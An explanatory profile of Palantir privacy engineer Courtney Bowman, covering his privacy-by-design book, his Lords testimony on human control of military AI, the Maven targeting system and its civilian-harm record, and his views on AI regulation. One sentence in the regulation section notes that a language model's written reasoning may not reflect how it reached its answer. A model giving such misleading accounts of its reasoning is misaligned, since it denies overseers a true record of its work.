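# Courtney Bowman of Palantir on Privacy, Civil Liberties and Military AI

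## Who is Courtney Bowman, and how does he think software can protect privacy?

Courtney Bowman is global director of privacy and civil liberties engineering at Palantir Technologies, an American company whose data software serves armed forces, police, immigration authorities and health agencies. His job is to reconcile that software with the privacy of the people whose records it holds. In 2015 he and three co-authors published a book on how engineers can do this, and he has since joined public debates about military AI, regulation and Palantir's government work.

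Palantir began in 2003 by building counterterrorism software for American intelligence agencies, and took on commercial customers later. It sells platforms on which customers join and analyse their own data, and its annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K*, lists four. Gotham lets defence and intelligence users combine data from many sensors and sources. Foundry does much the same for the everyday operations of companies and public bodies. AIP, which Palantir began to deploy in 2023, connects large language models from other firms to a customer's data, and Apollo delivers updates to the other three. Revenue rose 96% to $2.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Gerut (2026) reported in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*. That quarter, Palantir got more revenue from American companies than from the American government for the first time, according to Dina (2026) in *Palantir's US commercial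 revenue tops government for the first time*.

Bowman earned degrees in physics and philosophy at Stanford, then spent several years at Google working on quantitative analytics, auction design and pricing. According to *Courtney Bowman*, a profile by his book's publisher, O'Reilly, he joined Palantir in 2010 as an in-house privacy specialist and worked with police, criminal justice, health and social services agencies on sharing information. An older profile, also titled *Courtney Bowman*, by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists him as co-director of the privacy team. He had his present title by March 2026, when he spoke at a Harvard event that the Berkman Klein Center listed as *AI Surveillance, Privacy and Civil Liberties*.

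Palantir uses the term "privacy and civil liberties engineering" for building privacy protections into its software and advising on how customers use it. Palantir's job advertisement *Privacy and Civil Liberties Software Engineer* (2025) describes a team of software engineers, data scientists, lawyers and applied ethicists. John Grant, one of Bowman's co-authors, joined the team from the staff of a Senate committee, according to Lawfare's *John Grant*. Basil Jennings, who leads the team in Britain, worked on the National Health Service's pandemic and vaccination platforms, according to the Open Data Institute's *Basil Jennings*. Palantir has also set up a council of outside privacy experts, which it describes as independent, to advise the team.

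### The book and its thesis

Courtney Bowman wrote *The Architecture of Privacy* (2015) with Ari Gesher, John K. Grant and Daniel Slate. The four met through Palantir. They write in the preface that the book "is for privacy beginners", and they aim it at engineers who suspect that their product raises a privacy problem but do not have ten years to study case law.

They argue that protections should be designed into a system from the start, largely for practical reasons. A protection that engineers add late tends to get in the way of the work, and people who find it cumbersome look for shortcuts that defeat it. One built into the core product can go almost unnoticed. This approach is usually called privacy by design, and they do not claim to have invented it. They took their title and much of their outlook from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software code governs what people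 can do much as law does.

They also argue to lawmakers that policy can do more than allow or forbid a technology. Legislators who understand the available controls can require particular ones, and the book is also meant to give them a list from which they can choose.

According to the preface, the book does not represent Palantir's views, although the authors thank Palantir's engineers for building many of the architectures in it. It matters whether Bowman is writing for himself or for the company. What he writes in his own name is evidence of what he thinks, whereas a letter he signed for Palantir, such as the one in March 2026 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is primarily a corporate position that he has agreed to answer for. A Palantir document without his name is evidence only of the company's position.

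### One search, from login to deletion

An invented case shows how the controls work together. A city police force has cameras that photograph the licence plate of every passing car. For each sighting, the system stores the plate, time, place and picture for 90 days. Burglars have emptied a warehouse overnight, a witness remembers a van's plate, and an investigator is about to search for it.

Before the investigator sees anything, the software applies its access controls, the rules on who may see or change which data. Bowman and his co-authors want these to be much more fine-grained than a password that opens everything. A rule can cover a whole system, one record, or one cell within a record. It can let someone read a record, change it, or only learn that it exists. So she may search sightings but not alter them, and cannot see any that belong to an internal corruption inquiry. A clerk in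 the parking office gets no results.

*Security architecture*, a chapter that O'Reilly also released separately, argues that these rules must run on the server. If the full data travelled to the investigator's laptop and a program there hid the forbidden parts, she might get round the program. The server should also limit the speed and volume of downloads. A user who fetches 10,000 documents in ten seconds should at least set off an alert. The chapter acknowledges that once somebody has copied data to a local disk, only policy and trust protect it.

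Access controls keep out people who have no legitimate reason to use the data, and they make bulk theft harder. They don't stop an investigator who is authorized to search sightings from looking up where her former husband parks. The authors also point out that somebody has to configure the controls, and a force that gives every officer the widest permissions effectively has none.

The search for the former husband is the kind of problem that the authors take up in *Data Revelation*. There they separate a right to know, which access controls establish, from a need to know, which depends on the task in hand. Three techniques hold a user to the need:

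- Selective revelation shows only part of a record at first. The investigator learns that cameras caught the van four times in the past month, in two districts. The exact places, times and pictures stay hidden.
- Purpose-driven revelation makes the next step depend on a reason. She enters the case number of the burglary and explains why she needs the sightings.
- Scope-driven revelation limits what she then sees to the extent of the task, here the night of the burglary and the streets around the warehouse. The van's trip to a clinic two weeks earlier does not appear.

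In a Yale law and technology journal article that predates the book, Taipale recommended combining selective revelation with strong credentials and auditing, so that analysts could study behaviour without immediately learning whose it was.

This kind of revelation discourages idle browsing and keeps a burglary inquiry from producing a month-long record of someone's movements. But the software can't reliably tell a true reason from a false one. An investigator who enters a real case number to search for her ex-husband's plate may well get her answer. The authors' warning about cumbersome features also applies here, because an officer who has to justify forty searches in a shift will soon paste the same sentence into each one.

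A 2022 Palantir brochure, which does not carry Bowman's name, describes a commercial use of the technique. A large European telecommunications company masks personal data cell by cell, and its customer support staff record a specific purpose before the software decrypts any of it. They do this several thousand times a day, so the technique is workable at the scale of a large business. But at that volume, it is unlikely that anybody weighs each purpose, and Palantir does not report how many requests a supervisor questioned or refused.

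Suppose now that the van left the city, and that the neighbouring county has its own cameras. The two forces could pool all their sightings in one database, but in a federated system each owner keeps its data and makes at least some of the decisions about access to it. The investigator's query goes to the county, which replies according to its own rules. It might answer requests about burglaries but refuse requests about parking fines. The introduction to the book's part on oversight presents this as a way to share data while its owner keeps watch over it. It also avoids storing all the data in one place, where a single thief could steal it all.

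A careless county can still approve every request for its data, and it no longer fully controls what it shares. The authors recommend that shared data move from server to server, which makes its origin easier to track, but being able to track a copy gives a county less control than being able to recall it. In the letter that Bowman signed, Palantir describes its government business in somewhat similar terms: each customer's installation is legally, technically and operationally distinct, and agreements between departments govern any sharing.

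### Who reads the log

Throughout the search, the software has been recording who did what, and when, in an audit log. The entry for this search holds the investigator's name, the plate, her stated purpose and the sightings she opened. The log is stored on a separate system that she cannot alter. A team responsible for catching misuse by insiders reviews it and would see if she had looked up her former husband.

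Administrators are harder to monitor than investigators because they run the monitoring systems. Bowman and his co-authors therefore divide the people around a system into five roles: the end user, and separate administrators for the application, the operating system, the hardware and the network. Each level of administrator commonly inherits all the powers of the level below. The authors instead want no overlap between the roles' powers, and no role to control the logs of its own actions. Administrators would also connect through an intermediate machine, a "jumphost", which records every command they issue.

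They acknowledge that this has limits. The application administrator needs to understand what is in the system and traditionally can see all of it. A system administrator with unrestricted "superuser" powers can disguise a sequence of commands so well that automatic monitoring is useless, and even an expert colleague may have to reconstruct the state of the machine to work out what a command did. When they wrote, there was no practical way to audit compiled programs. They propose avoiding direct superuser access except in emergencies. Instead, administrators would write each change as a script, a second administrator would review it, and an automated system would install it.

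A log deters misuse and helps to prove it afterwards, but it does not stop the first offence. It is also worth little unless it leads to action. Bowman and his co-authors write that "someone must actually read those logs", and that person must then act on what they find. In 2015 they recommended logs that resist tampering or at least reveal it. Palantir went further in the 2026 letter and called its audit log "indelible", while conceding that any software carries a risk of misuse. A permanent log is useful in an investigation, but it does not help the former husband if nobody reads it.

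The van's sightings are due for deletion after 90 days. *Data Retention and Data Purging* defines retention as a policy that data must leave the system, or at least become unavailable to general users. Those who set the period have to balance privacy, law and storage limits against the usefulness of the data and the case for transparency. Deletion prevents uses that nobody had in mind at the start, such as a later police chief searching this spring's sightings for cars near a demonstration.

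Purging a digital record is more complicated than shredding paper, however, and the authors describe a range of methods. If a force only removes a sighting from search results, an administrator can still see it. If the force erases it from its main database, it may survive in a backup, in the burglary file or in another force's copy. The audit log's entry for the search also still contains the plate. A force cannot quite have both complete accountability and complete deletion, so it has to decide how much detail the log should keep and for how long.

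*Enter the Privacy Engineer* gives a privacy engineer the job of keeping all of this working after the product ships. It defines the privacy engineer as the person responsible for seeing that a product's development and use are "consistent with your company's privacy values". In the plate example, the privacy engineer notices that half of the stated purposes are just the word "investigation", and redesigns the form or calls the police to ask why.

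The definition has a gap, because a company with poor values could employ an excellent privacy engineer. The authors partly address this by calling for other people, preferably outside the company, to challenge the privacy engineer's judgement, according to a review in Help Net Security, an information-security news site. Ten years after the book, *Defining Privacy Engineering as a Profession* (Samarin, Narla and colleagues, 2025) still described the role as "loosely defined", with large differences in duties, required skills and where the job sits within an organisation.

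### Limits of the method, and how reviewers received it

Bowman and his co-authors say that none of the controls in the book protects privacy automatically. They work only alongside law and policy, because deciding whether a use of data is legitimate often takes judgement that engineers cannot write into code. Bowman and his co-authors are sceptical of any product that promises otherwise. A system designed to govern itself will probably be too restrictive to be useful or too permissive to be safe. If it is too permissive, people may miss misuse because they believe the system is preventing it.

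In the plate example, the police force makes most of the judgements. It sets the permissions, decides which purposes are acceptable and appoints the people who read the logs. Palantir's critics question whether controls run by a customer can restrain that customer.

Another limit is that the book is mainly about managing data already collected, as the authors explain when introducing its first part. In *Personal Data and Privacy* they write that all the privacy controls in the world are useless on "irresponsibly collected data". Every step of the example assumed that the force photographs every passing car, and none of the controls helps anyone decide whether it should. This weakens the authors' remark that the choice is not simply to build or to ban. They are right that good controls can reduce the harm a plate database does. But the same controls would also reduce the harm from a far more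 intrusive database, so using them doesn't show that either database was worth building.

The book seems to have drawn few reviews. Help Net Security published a warm one in May 2016. The reviewer valued the book because technologists wrote it, while lawyers and policy scholars write most books in the field, and recommended it to academics and policymakers as well as engineers. The reviewer's only reservation was about the last chapter, on the future of privacy, much of which the authors admit is speculation.

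Paul Ohm, a law professor who has worked on re-identification (identifying the people in supposedly anonymous data), wrote the book's foreword, so his praise is not disinterested. In the foreword, which O'Reilly has put online, he credits the authors with "clarity and modesty" and calls the book very useful, though he is not ready to call it a classic. He also argues, in a point that applies to Bowman's whole approach, that an engineer can turn a flow of information up or down, but the decision about which setting violates somebody's privacy has to come from outside engineering, such as from the law department, the shareholders or the engineer's own moral compass.

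## What has Bowman told lawmakers about AI in war, and does his case hold up?

Bowman argues that in war, as in a police search, software should assemble the information and a person who can answer for the decision should make it. He put this case to the British House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee on 20 April 2023. He testified alongside Keith Dear, a former military intelligence officer then at the technology company Fujitsu; Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London; and James Black of the research institute RAND Europe. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records their exchanges.

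The same month, Palantir sent the committee its written *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023). It does not carry Bowman's name, but it closely matches his evidence.

Bowman is not known to have testified to the US Congress. Palantir's speakers there have been its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, at hearings, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, at a Senate forum.

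### Finding a target and deciding to strike it

Bowman gave the committee the example of a computer vision model that searches satellite images, marks possible targets and passes them to people, who decide what to do. The main benefit is time, which he considers one of the most valuable resources in war. Palantir extended the example to software that can direct a second sensor to look again, combine the result with other intelligence and suggest a weapon. A person then decides whether the target is legitimate and whether the likely civilian harm is acceptable, and Palantir wanted that final decision to remain human.

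The law of war requires forces to attack only military targets (distinction) and forbids attacks that would cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military gain (proportionality). Bowman said that machines may be very good at quantitative assessment, but that these rules call for value judgments, which belong to "moral human agents". He argued that people cannot program such judgments because they do not understand how they make them themselves. Palantir also argued in its submission that a senior officer can ask a person afterwards why they took somebody for a combatant, and can hold that person responsible for a mistake.

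Bowman also warned that machine assistance changes how people judge a decision. Under the just war tradition, they judge it by whether the decision-maker properly worked through distinction and proportionality. When a machine is involved, they focus instead on how often it gets the right result. Palantir described this as a change in kind, even if the machine makes fewer errors than a person would.

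Dear thought it was enough to judge by results. He proposed putting people and machines through the same scenarios and counting how often each attacked things that were not targets and how often each failed to spot things that were. He argued that if the machine made fewer of both errors, it would be unethical not to delegate to it, and a grieving parent might one day sue the Ministry of Defence for having refused. He also thought accountability needed no new rules, because the military already checks how it selected and trained a soldier who does something wrong, and it could check a machine's training data and orders in the same way.

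Dear's test suits distinction best, because an examiner can establish whether a vehicle was a tank or a bus. An examiner can't check proportionality in the same way, because no simulator can show how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify. Payne similarly saw no straightforward way to code the tension in the law of war between everyone's right to life and the requirement that commanders sometimes weigh numbers of deaths.

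But Bowman's argument has a weakness too, because people who cannot explain how they judge proportionality will find it hard to show that they judge it well. Black reminded the committee that soldiers get tired, angry and traumatised, and that a few commit war crimes. Bowman also limited his claim to machines in their "current and foreseeable forms", and AI has advanced a great deal since April 2023. The argument from accountability has held up better, because it does not depend on what machines can do. But it supports less than Bowman wants, because a commander could be held accountable for a weapon that chose its own targets, and Palantir's submission would require this of any commander who deployed one.

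Palantir did not rule out autonomous weapons. It adopted the Pentagon's definition of them as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It accepted existing defensive systems, and perhaps a weapon that attacks only tanks, in certain weather and on certain terrain, although it thought even that weapon might prove unfit for use after years of development. It doubted that society would ever accept a general-purpose version. Part of its case rested on driverless cars, whose promoters kept missing their deadlines. That comparison is weaker now that driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but they operate only within set service areas, the kind of narrow domain Palantir had in mind.

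### Keeping the person useful

A person at the end of the process helps only if they can tell when the software is wrong. Bowman therefore wanted systems that fail safely, meaning that designers expect failures and decide in advance when a human should step in. Palantir's examples were a manual override and a mode that switches off the AI while the rest of the system keeps running. The interface could also require users to look at the underlying data before they accept a conclusion. These measures matter most in a major war. A military that fears a devastating first strike will probably tune its software to raise too many alarms rather than too few, then rely on people to reject the false ones.

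Bowman said operators also need training in the system's limits and in the confidence scores that accompany its results. If a model labels an object a tank with a score of 0.9, an operator can read that as a 90% chance only if tests under similar conditions have shown that nine in ten objects with that label and score were tanks. The score also doesn't indicate who is near the object.

Payne agreed that training helps against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, but he was much less confident that people would stay in charge. He called "meaningful human control", the demand that a person keep real power over a decision to use force, "the last trench-line" in a long retreat. At first a person had to approve each action, but later a person only had to supervise and be able to intervene. He thought real control was feasible for a nuclear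 launch, where leaders might have twenty minutes, and impossible for a ship's gun firing at an incoming missile. Most decisions fall between the two, and he expected technology to keep changing where control is feasible.

Payne's objection is harder for Bowman to answer than Dear's. Dear questions whether a person is necessary, while Payne doubts that a person who is formally present will do what Bowman's argument requires. Training operators doesn't give them more time, and an interface that makes them inspect the data slows them down. A military that bought the software for its speed has a reason to remove that step.

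Bowman's one recommendation to the British government was to "invest in field to learn" by moving AI quickly into realistic operations, where its practical and ethical problems become apparent. He complained of programmes that perfect a technology in the laboratory, then find it falls short in use. He was also impatient with "academic trolleyology", philosophers' puzzles about whom a runaway vehicle should hit.

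He is right that a confusing screen or a gap in the data may be discovered only when tired people use a system under pressure. But his advice covered two different things, near-real-life work with the armed forces and "real-world operational deployment". Unlike in an exercise, misidentifying a target in an operation may kill a family. An officer also cannot learn from experience alone how much civilian harm is too much, which is roughly what the trolley puzzles are about.

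The committee's final report, *Proceed with Caution* (December 2023), urged the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapon systems. Palantir had also suggested this, but that does not show that Bowman or his company persuaded the committee.

### Can a supplier act as a moral check?

The Bishop of Coventry asked the witnesses about a Ministry of Defence statement that private companies act as a check on the military because they will refuse work they disapprove of. Dear answered that the history of corporate capitalism, starting with the East India Company, gives little reason to think so. He said companies take up ethical causes when their customers care about them, but the motive is still profit. Payne agreed, and recalled that Google had set up an ethics board and soon closed it.

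Bowman accepted that society should not outsource its morality to companies. But he said some "mission-oriented companies" build moral responsibility into their core business, unlike some of the consumer-facing firms "coming out of California". He gave the Lords committee no example of a contract that such a company had turned down, which would have been the best evidence for his claim.

Palantir has a great deal of money at stake. Its Maven Smart System is military software for finding targets and planning strikes. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for 2027, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS. In *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, Wakeman (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the company that work in August 2026 under a memo that orders agencies to find uses for Palantir's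 software. Poland signed a five-year Maven contract worth about $300 million in November, according to Weeks (2026) in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software*. A company can earn such sums and still behave responsibly, but they mean that its own description of its motives cannot settle the matter.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is a better test. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the sort of Californian company that Bowman had contrasted with mission-oriented ones. Claude supplied Maven's language functions through Palantir's platform. According to CSIS, when the Pentagon renegotiated Anthropic's contract, it demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude and the removal of terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply chain risk, which obliges other contractors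 to remove Claude from their Pentagon work, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months.

Anthropic challenged the designation in court, at first with mixed results, according to CSIS. By October, Sankar was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

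So a company can accept a real loss to keep a moral limit, which counts against Dear's more sweeping remarks about profit. But if Sankar is right, the limit did not restrict the customer for long. A supplier's refusal can restrain the military only while the military cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere, and a senior Pentagon official has said the Pentagon will never again depend on a single model.

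Palantir would be much harder to replace than one language model, so it has more leverage than Anthropic had, but it seems reluctant to claim that leverage. *Palantir says militaries own AI targeting calls*, an article on a small AI news site, reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir in Britain, has said that militaries, not the supplier, are responsible for how they use Maven. That may be a sensible division of legal responsibility, but it is a more modest claim than Bowman made to the Lords.

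### Maven in 2026

In 2023, Dear could not name one AI project that had changed how British forces fight. American forces now use Maven in every regional command, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to apply AI to drone footage and other intelligence. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir soon stepped in. The Maven Smart System is the platform where users see and act on the results. CSIS describes how they use it to plan and order a strike. The software puts data from many sources on one map, and the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision models draw a yellow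 box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

This is close to the process Bowman described, with people checking the label and ordering the strike. Palantir can automate more of the later steps. According to Rozouvan in *Special Report*, its representatives told the defence publication Janes in May 2026 that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent the target straight to an aircraft's fire control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, Palantir's defence lead in Britain, said that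 a human remains in the loop and that militaries can decide how much to automate, within the law.

The order of these steps matters for proportionality, which depends on the weapon and on who is near the target when the weapon hits. Someone who approves a target before the system has selected a weapon must judge the harm without knowing which weapon will be used. A pilot can still hold fire, but a set of coordinates alone gives the pilot no reason to. Maven is still not an autonomous weapon system under the Pentagon's definition, because a person approves each target. Palantir itself warned in 2023 that a definition limited to full autonomy would draw attention away from the ethical problems of partly automated targeting.

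The reported gains in speed and staffing are large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than 2,000, according to CSIS. In the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, although staff working in parallel may have had far longer for each one. CSIS also states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover only speed and staffing, not how often the targets were correct.

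Higher speed also complicates Dear's comparison of error rates. If a force strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same. Bowman's main safeguard is the trained operator, so training has to keep up with the number of users, which CSIS puts at roughly 80,000, up from 20,000 in May 2025. CSIS doesn't say how many of them have had suitable training.

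### Evidence on civilian harm

In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's AI detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi (2026) describes the attack in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the civilian harm monitor Airwars, and relies on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson for Maven's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

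On this account, software found the object and a person then decided, which is the order Bowman recommends. The AI correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander did not know who was in it, and the detection did not provide that information.

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's AI arrived there in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars counted 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, since 153 strikes at the old rate would have killed about 60 civilians. But deaths per strike also rose by about a third.

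These figures do not show that AI caused the deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the conditions for a strike. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are weak evidence about the platform Palantir sells today, because they concern the early years of Project Maven's computer vision. But they count against any confident claim that the technology made those strikes safer, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had.

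Somalia is also relevant to "field to learn". Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, and the official in charge of integrating the system told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. That was years before Bowman gave evidence, and he did not propose anything of the kind. But it shows a risk of early deployment, because forces learn from the field only if somebody investigates the mistakes, and investigation may be weakest in the places where a new weapon is easiest to try out.

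The American institutions that would do this have weakened. The Pentagon has sharply cut its work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk of civilian harm, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Yet no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after grave civilian harm. The accidental bombing of an Iranian school, whose possible causes the online magazine Pirate Wires has discussed, is the kind of case that needs such a rule. Because Maven supports nearly every strike, its involvement in a mistake reveals little about whether the model, the data or a person was at fault.

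In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* described a new focus on civilian protection at the company and linked it to the challenge Palantir faces in a divided Washington. Palantir had already made civilian protection part of its case to the Lords in 2023. To show that Maven protects civilians, Palantir or its customers would have to publish how often the system's users misidentify targets, and how many civilians die per strike in similar operations with and without it.

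## How does Bowman think AI should be regulated and held to account?

Bowman wants most AI rules to be specific to an industry, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. His fullest statement of this view is Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy "Request for Information"*, which he signed in 2023 with Arnav Jagasia, a lead on his team. The White House science office had asked what the country's AI priorities should be. Palantir reused parts of its earlier answers to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration and the Federal Trade Commission.

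### Rules for each industry

Palantir argued that no single law can deal with every risk in every sector, since many risks come from how an organisation uses a system. Suppose a model misreads a number on a scanned form. In a shop's returns department the mistake delays a refund, but in a hospital it can change a dose. A health regulator already knows how hospitals check doses, so it can judge how much testing the model needs. Palantir wanted agencies with that kind of knowledge to have the resources and discretion to act on it.

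Palantir accepted that some general principles could apply across sectors, and it favoured "(soft) harmonization" of existing AI rules at the federal level, partly to make compliance cheaper. It also praised the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which applies to nearly every industry.

That praise fits poorly with the claim that a law for all sectors is unworkable. The EU's AI Act is another counterexample. Bowman explained on the podcast Law, disrupted (2024) that the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and attaches different obligations to each. One law can therefore treat a hospital differently from a shop. Bowman's argument is strong only against a law that imposes the same detailed requirements on both.

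General-purpose models are harder to regulate by sector, because the same language model can summarise patients' notes, intelligence reports and office email. Claude, for instance, was used inside Maven while other customers used it for ordinary tasks. A defence agency can test such a model on its own reports, but it can't easily correct a fault that the developer introduced in training. A health regulator would then have to find the same fault again. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home may not be in any regulated sector.

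In 2023, Palantir said that somebody should state plainly which uses a general-purpose model is unsuited to, and that technical measures should limit misuse. That is sensible, but such a model has too many possible uses for anyone to list all the unsuitable ones. It would make more sense for one regulator to oversee training and general testing while sector regulators oversee particular uses. Palantir did not propose this, though its acceptance of general principles is compatible with it.

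In its response to OSTP, Palantir said little about generative AI in particular. It expected language models to let military staff query complex software in plain English and to help programmers find security flaws. But when OSTP asked about the risks of generative AI in federal services, Palantir answered that question together with four others and did not mention generative AI.

Palantir (2025) was more specific in an unsigned reply to Representative Lori Trahan, who was working to reform the Privacy Act, the 1974 law on federal records about individuals. It warned that a model may repeat personal data it memorised in training. To reduce other errors, it recommended connecting models to trusted data, passing arithmetic to a calculator and prompting models to write out their reasoning. Written reasoning offers limited assurance, because it may not reflect how the model produced its answer.

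### What suppliers and users would have to do

Suppose a hospital buys a model that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Under the proposals Bowman signed, the model would come with documentation of its training, intended use and known limits. A doctor might learn from the documentation that the developers trained the model only on adults, and decide not to use it on the children's ward.

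For sensitive uses like this one, Palantir suggested that the system deny access by default, so that nobody sees anything without specific permission. It said the same restrictions could apply to the model, so that it could not read records from wards it does not serve. Once in use, the model would produce logs and performance data, which might show, for example, that nurses dismiss nine alerts in ten.

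Palantir also wanted accountability to cover the whole system for its whole life. A correct alert is useless if it goes to a nurse who is off duty, and a model that worked well last year may fail after the hospital changes its blood test. Bowman told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee that people thinking about regulation had neglected this kind of maintenance. Palantir proposed contracts that require updates over time instead of a fixed capability.

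These are good engineering practices that would help anyone investigating a patient's death, but they are less convincing as regulation. Palantir told OSTP that monitoring tools should be a requirement, especially in consequential domains, but it would only "encourage" strong security. It proposed no penalty for misleading documentation and did not say who would check it. Drawing on its FTC answer, it said systems should allow outside oversight as well as internal audits, which is weaker than a duty to undergo an audit. NTIA asked about compulsory audits and licensing in 2023, and by March 2024 it was calling for audits of high-risk AI, according to Axios (2024).

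Accountability for the whole system also extends to Palantir. In a 2020 blog post, quoted in NYU Stern's *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows*, the company called itself a data processor and said its customers decide what can be done with their data. But if the alert fails because of the software that delivers it, the hospital is not solely at fault. Palantir can call itself a data processor and also support accountability for the whole system only if its contracts make clear which failures it will take responsibility for.

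### Why a system cannot be fair in every way

When a member of the Lords committee suggested that satellite, weather and sensor data would be accurate and unbiased, Bowman replied that no data is unbiased, because every sensor records the world from a particular position and in a particular part of the spectrum. He added that developers can't optimise every measure of fairness at once, so they have to choose between them, and he thought the choice should be part of a public debate.

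In a hypothetical example of the conflict, a classifier catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Developers apply it to two groups of 1,000 people each. True cases make up half of the first group and a tenth of the second.

| | 500 true cases in 1,000 | 100 true cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 47% |

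The classifier is fair if fairness means equal error rates in both groups, but a flag in the second group is more likely to be wrong than right. Developers could raise the share of correct flags in that group from 47% to 89% by cutting its wrong flags from 90 to 10. But then a person who is not a true case would have a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged in the first group and about a 1% chance in the second. A classifier that wrongly flags some people cannot equalise both error rates and also make flags equally reliable when the groups contain different shares of true cases.

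The same arithmetic supports Bowman's view that risk depends on context. If half the vehicles on a test range are military, a target recognition model with these error rates is correct 89% of the time when it flags a vehicle as military. In a town where one vehicle in ten is military, most of the same model's flags are wrong.

Palantir recommended that an AI programme choose its measures deliberately and document the consequences. Payne, the strategy professor, was sceptical even of auditing the data, because people cannot agree on what fairness is. But an auditor could report every row of the table without deciding which matters most. Palantir's recommendation falls short of the public debate Bowman wanted, since a police force could document its choice without publishing it.

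### Buying rules instead of laws

On military AI, Bowman trusted buyers more than legislators. When he told the Lords that weapons systems should remain useful over the long term, the chair asked whether this would need regulation and international agreement. "I do not know that regulation is necessary," he answered. He thought it might be useful, but he preferred firmer expectations that developers would have to treat as hard requirements. He was speaking only about how to make systems last, and elsewhere in the session he said that existing national and international law should continue to bind these technologies.

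Procurement has advantages because a defence ministry can change a contract faster than a parliament can pass a law, and can withhold payment. But the ministry has to understand what it is buying and be able to buy something else. Black, the RAND Europe witness, questioned whether the British government had the necessary skills, and said that Britain's defence spending would be a tiny part of a multinational technology company's revenue. The Pentagon is a much bigger customer, but its no-bid award to Palantir makes a threat to switch suppliers less credible. Civilians near a target are not party to the contract and cannot enforce it.

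Bowman proposed open standards to address supplier lock-in. With common data formats and interfaces between programs, a customer can move its data or replace one component. He argued that companies confident in their products should welcome this. Dear wanted such standards in every defence tender. Open standards would help, but a military that left Maven would also have to rebuild its permissions, working procedures and links to weapons, and retrain tens of thousands of users.

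### American policy since 2023

When Bowman signed the OSTP response, Washington was moving towards more rules for government AI. Revesz (2024), a White House budget official, described two memos that resulted from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, one on managing the risks of AI that agencies use and one on buying it responsibly. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, according to CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) sought ideas for a plan that would prevent "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies. The budget office replaced both memos that April, but kept testing and monitoring duties for high-impact uses outside national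 security.

Palantir (2025) sent its ideas in March, in a document without Bowman's name. The company argued that the importance of context justifies investment, including in small government teams trained to test AI in the setting where an agency will use it. These teams are Palantir's best answer to the question of who would enforce procurement requirements. The company still called for access controls, data deletion and records of where data came from, but it did not repeat the call for industry-by-industry regulation.

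Much of the rest was about getting agencies to buy more AI and buy it faster. Palantir wanted every agency to aim to spend 1% of its budget on AI and to complete a flagship AI project within nine months. It also stressed that under federal purchasing law, agencies should modify their requirements so that commercial products can meet them. This conflicts with Bowman's advice to the Lords, because a requirement is not very firm if the buyer has to adjust it to suit the product.

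In its reply to Trahan, Palantir was more willing to restrict its government customers. It supported limits on data sharing within agencies and suggested keeping audit logs for longer than the current default of 18 months. It wanted outside bodies with real powers to review agencies' privacy practices, though not to monitor their daily work. But it offered no advice on whether Congress should strengthen people's right to sue under the Privacy Act, the only remedy that would not depend on oversight by other officials.

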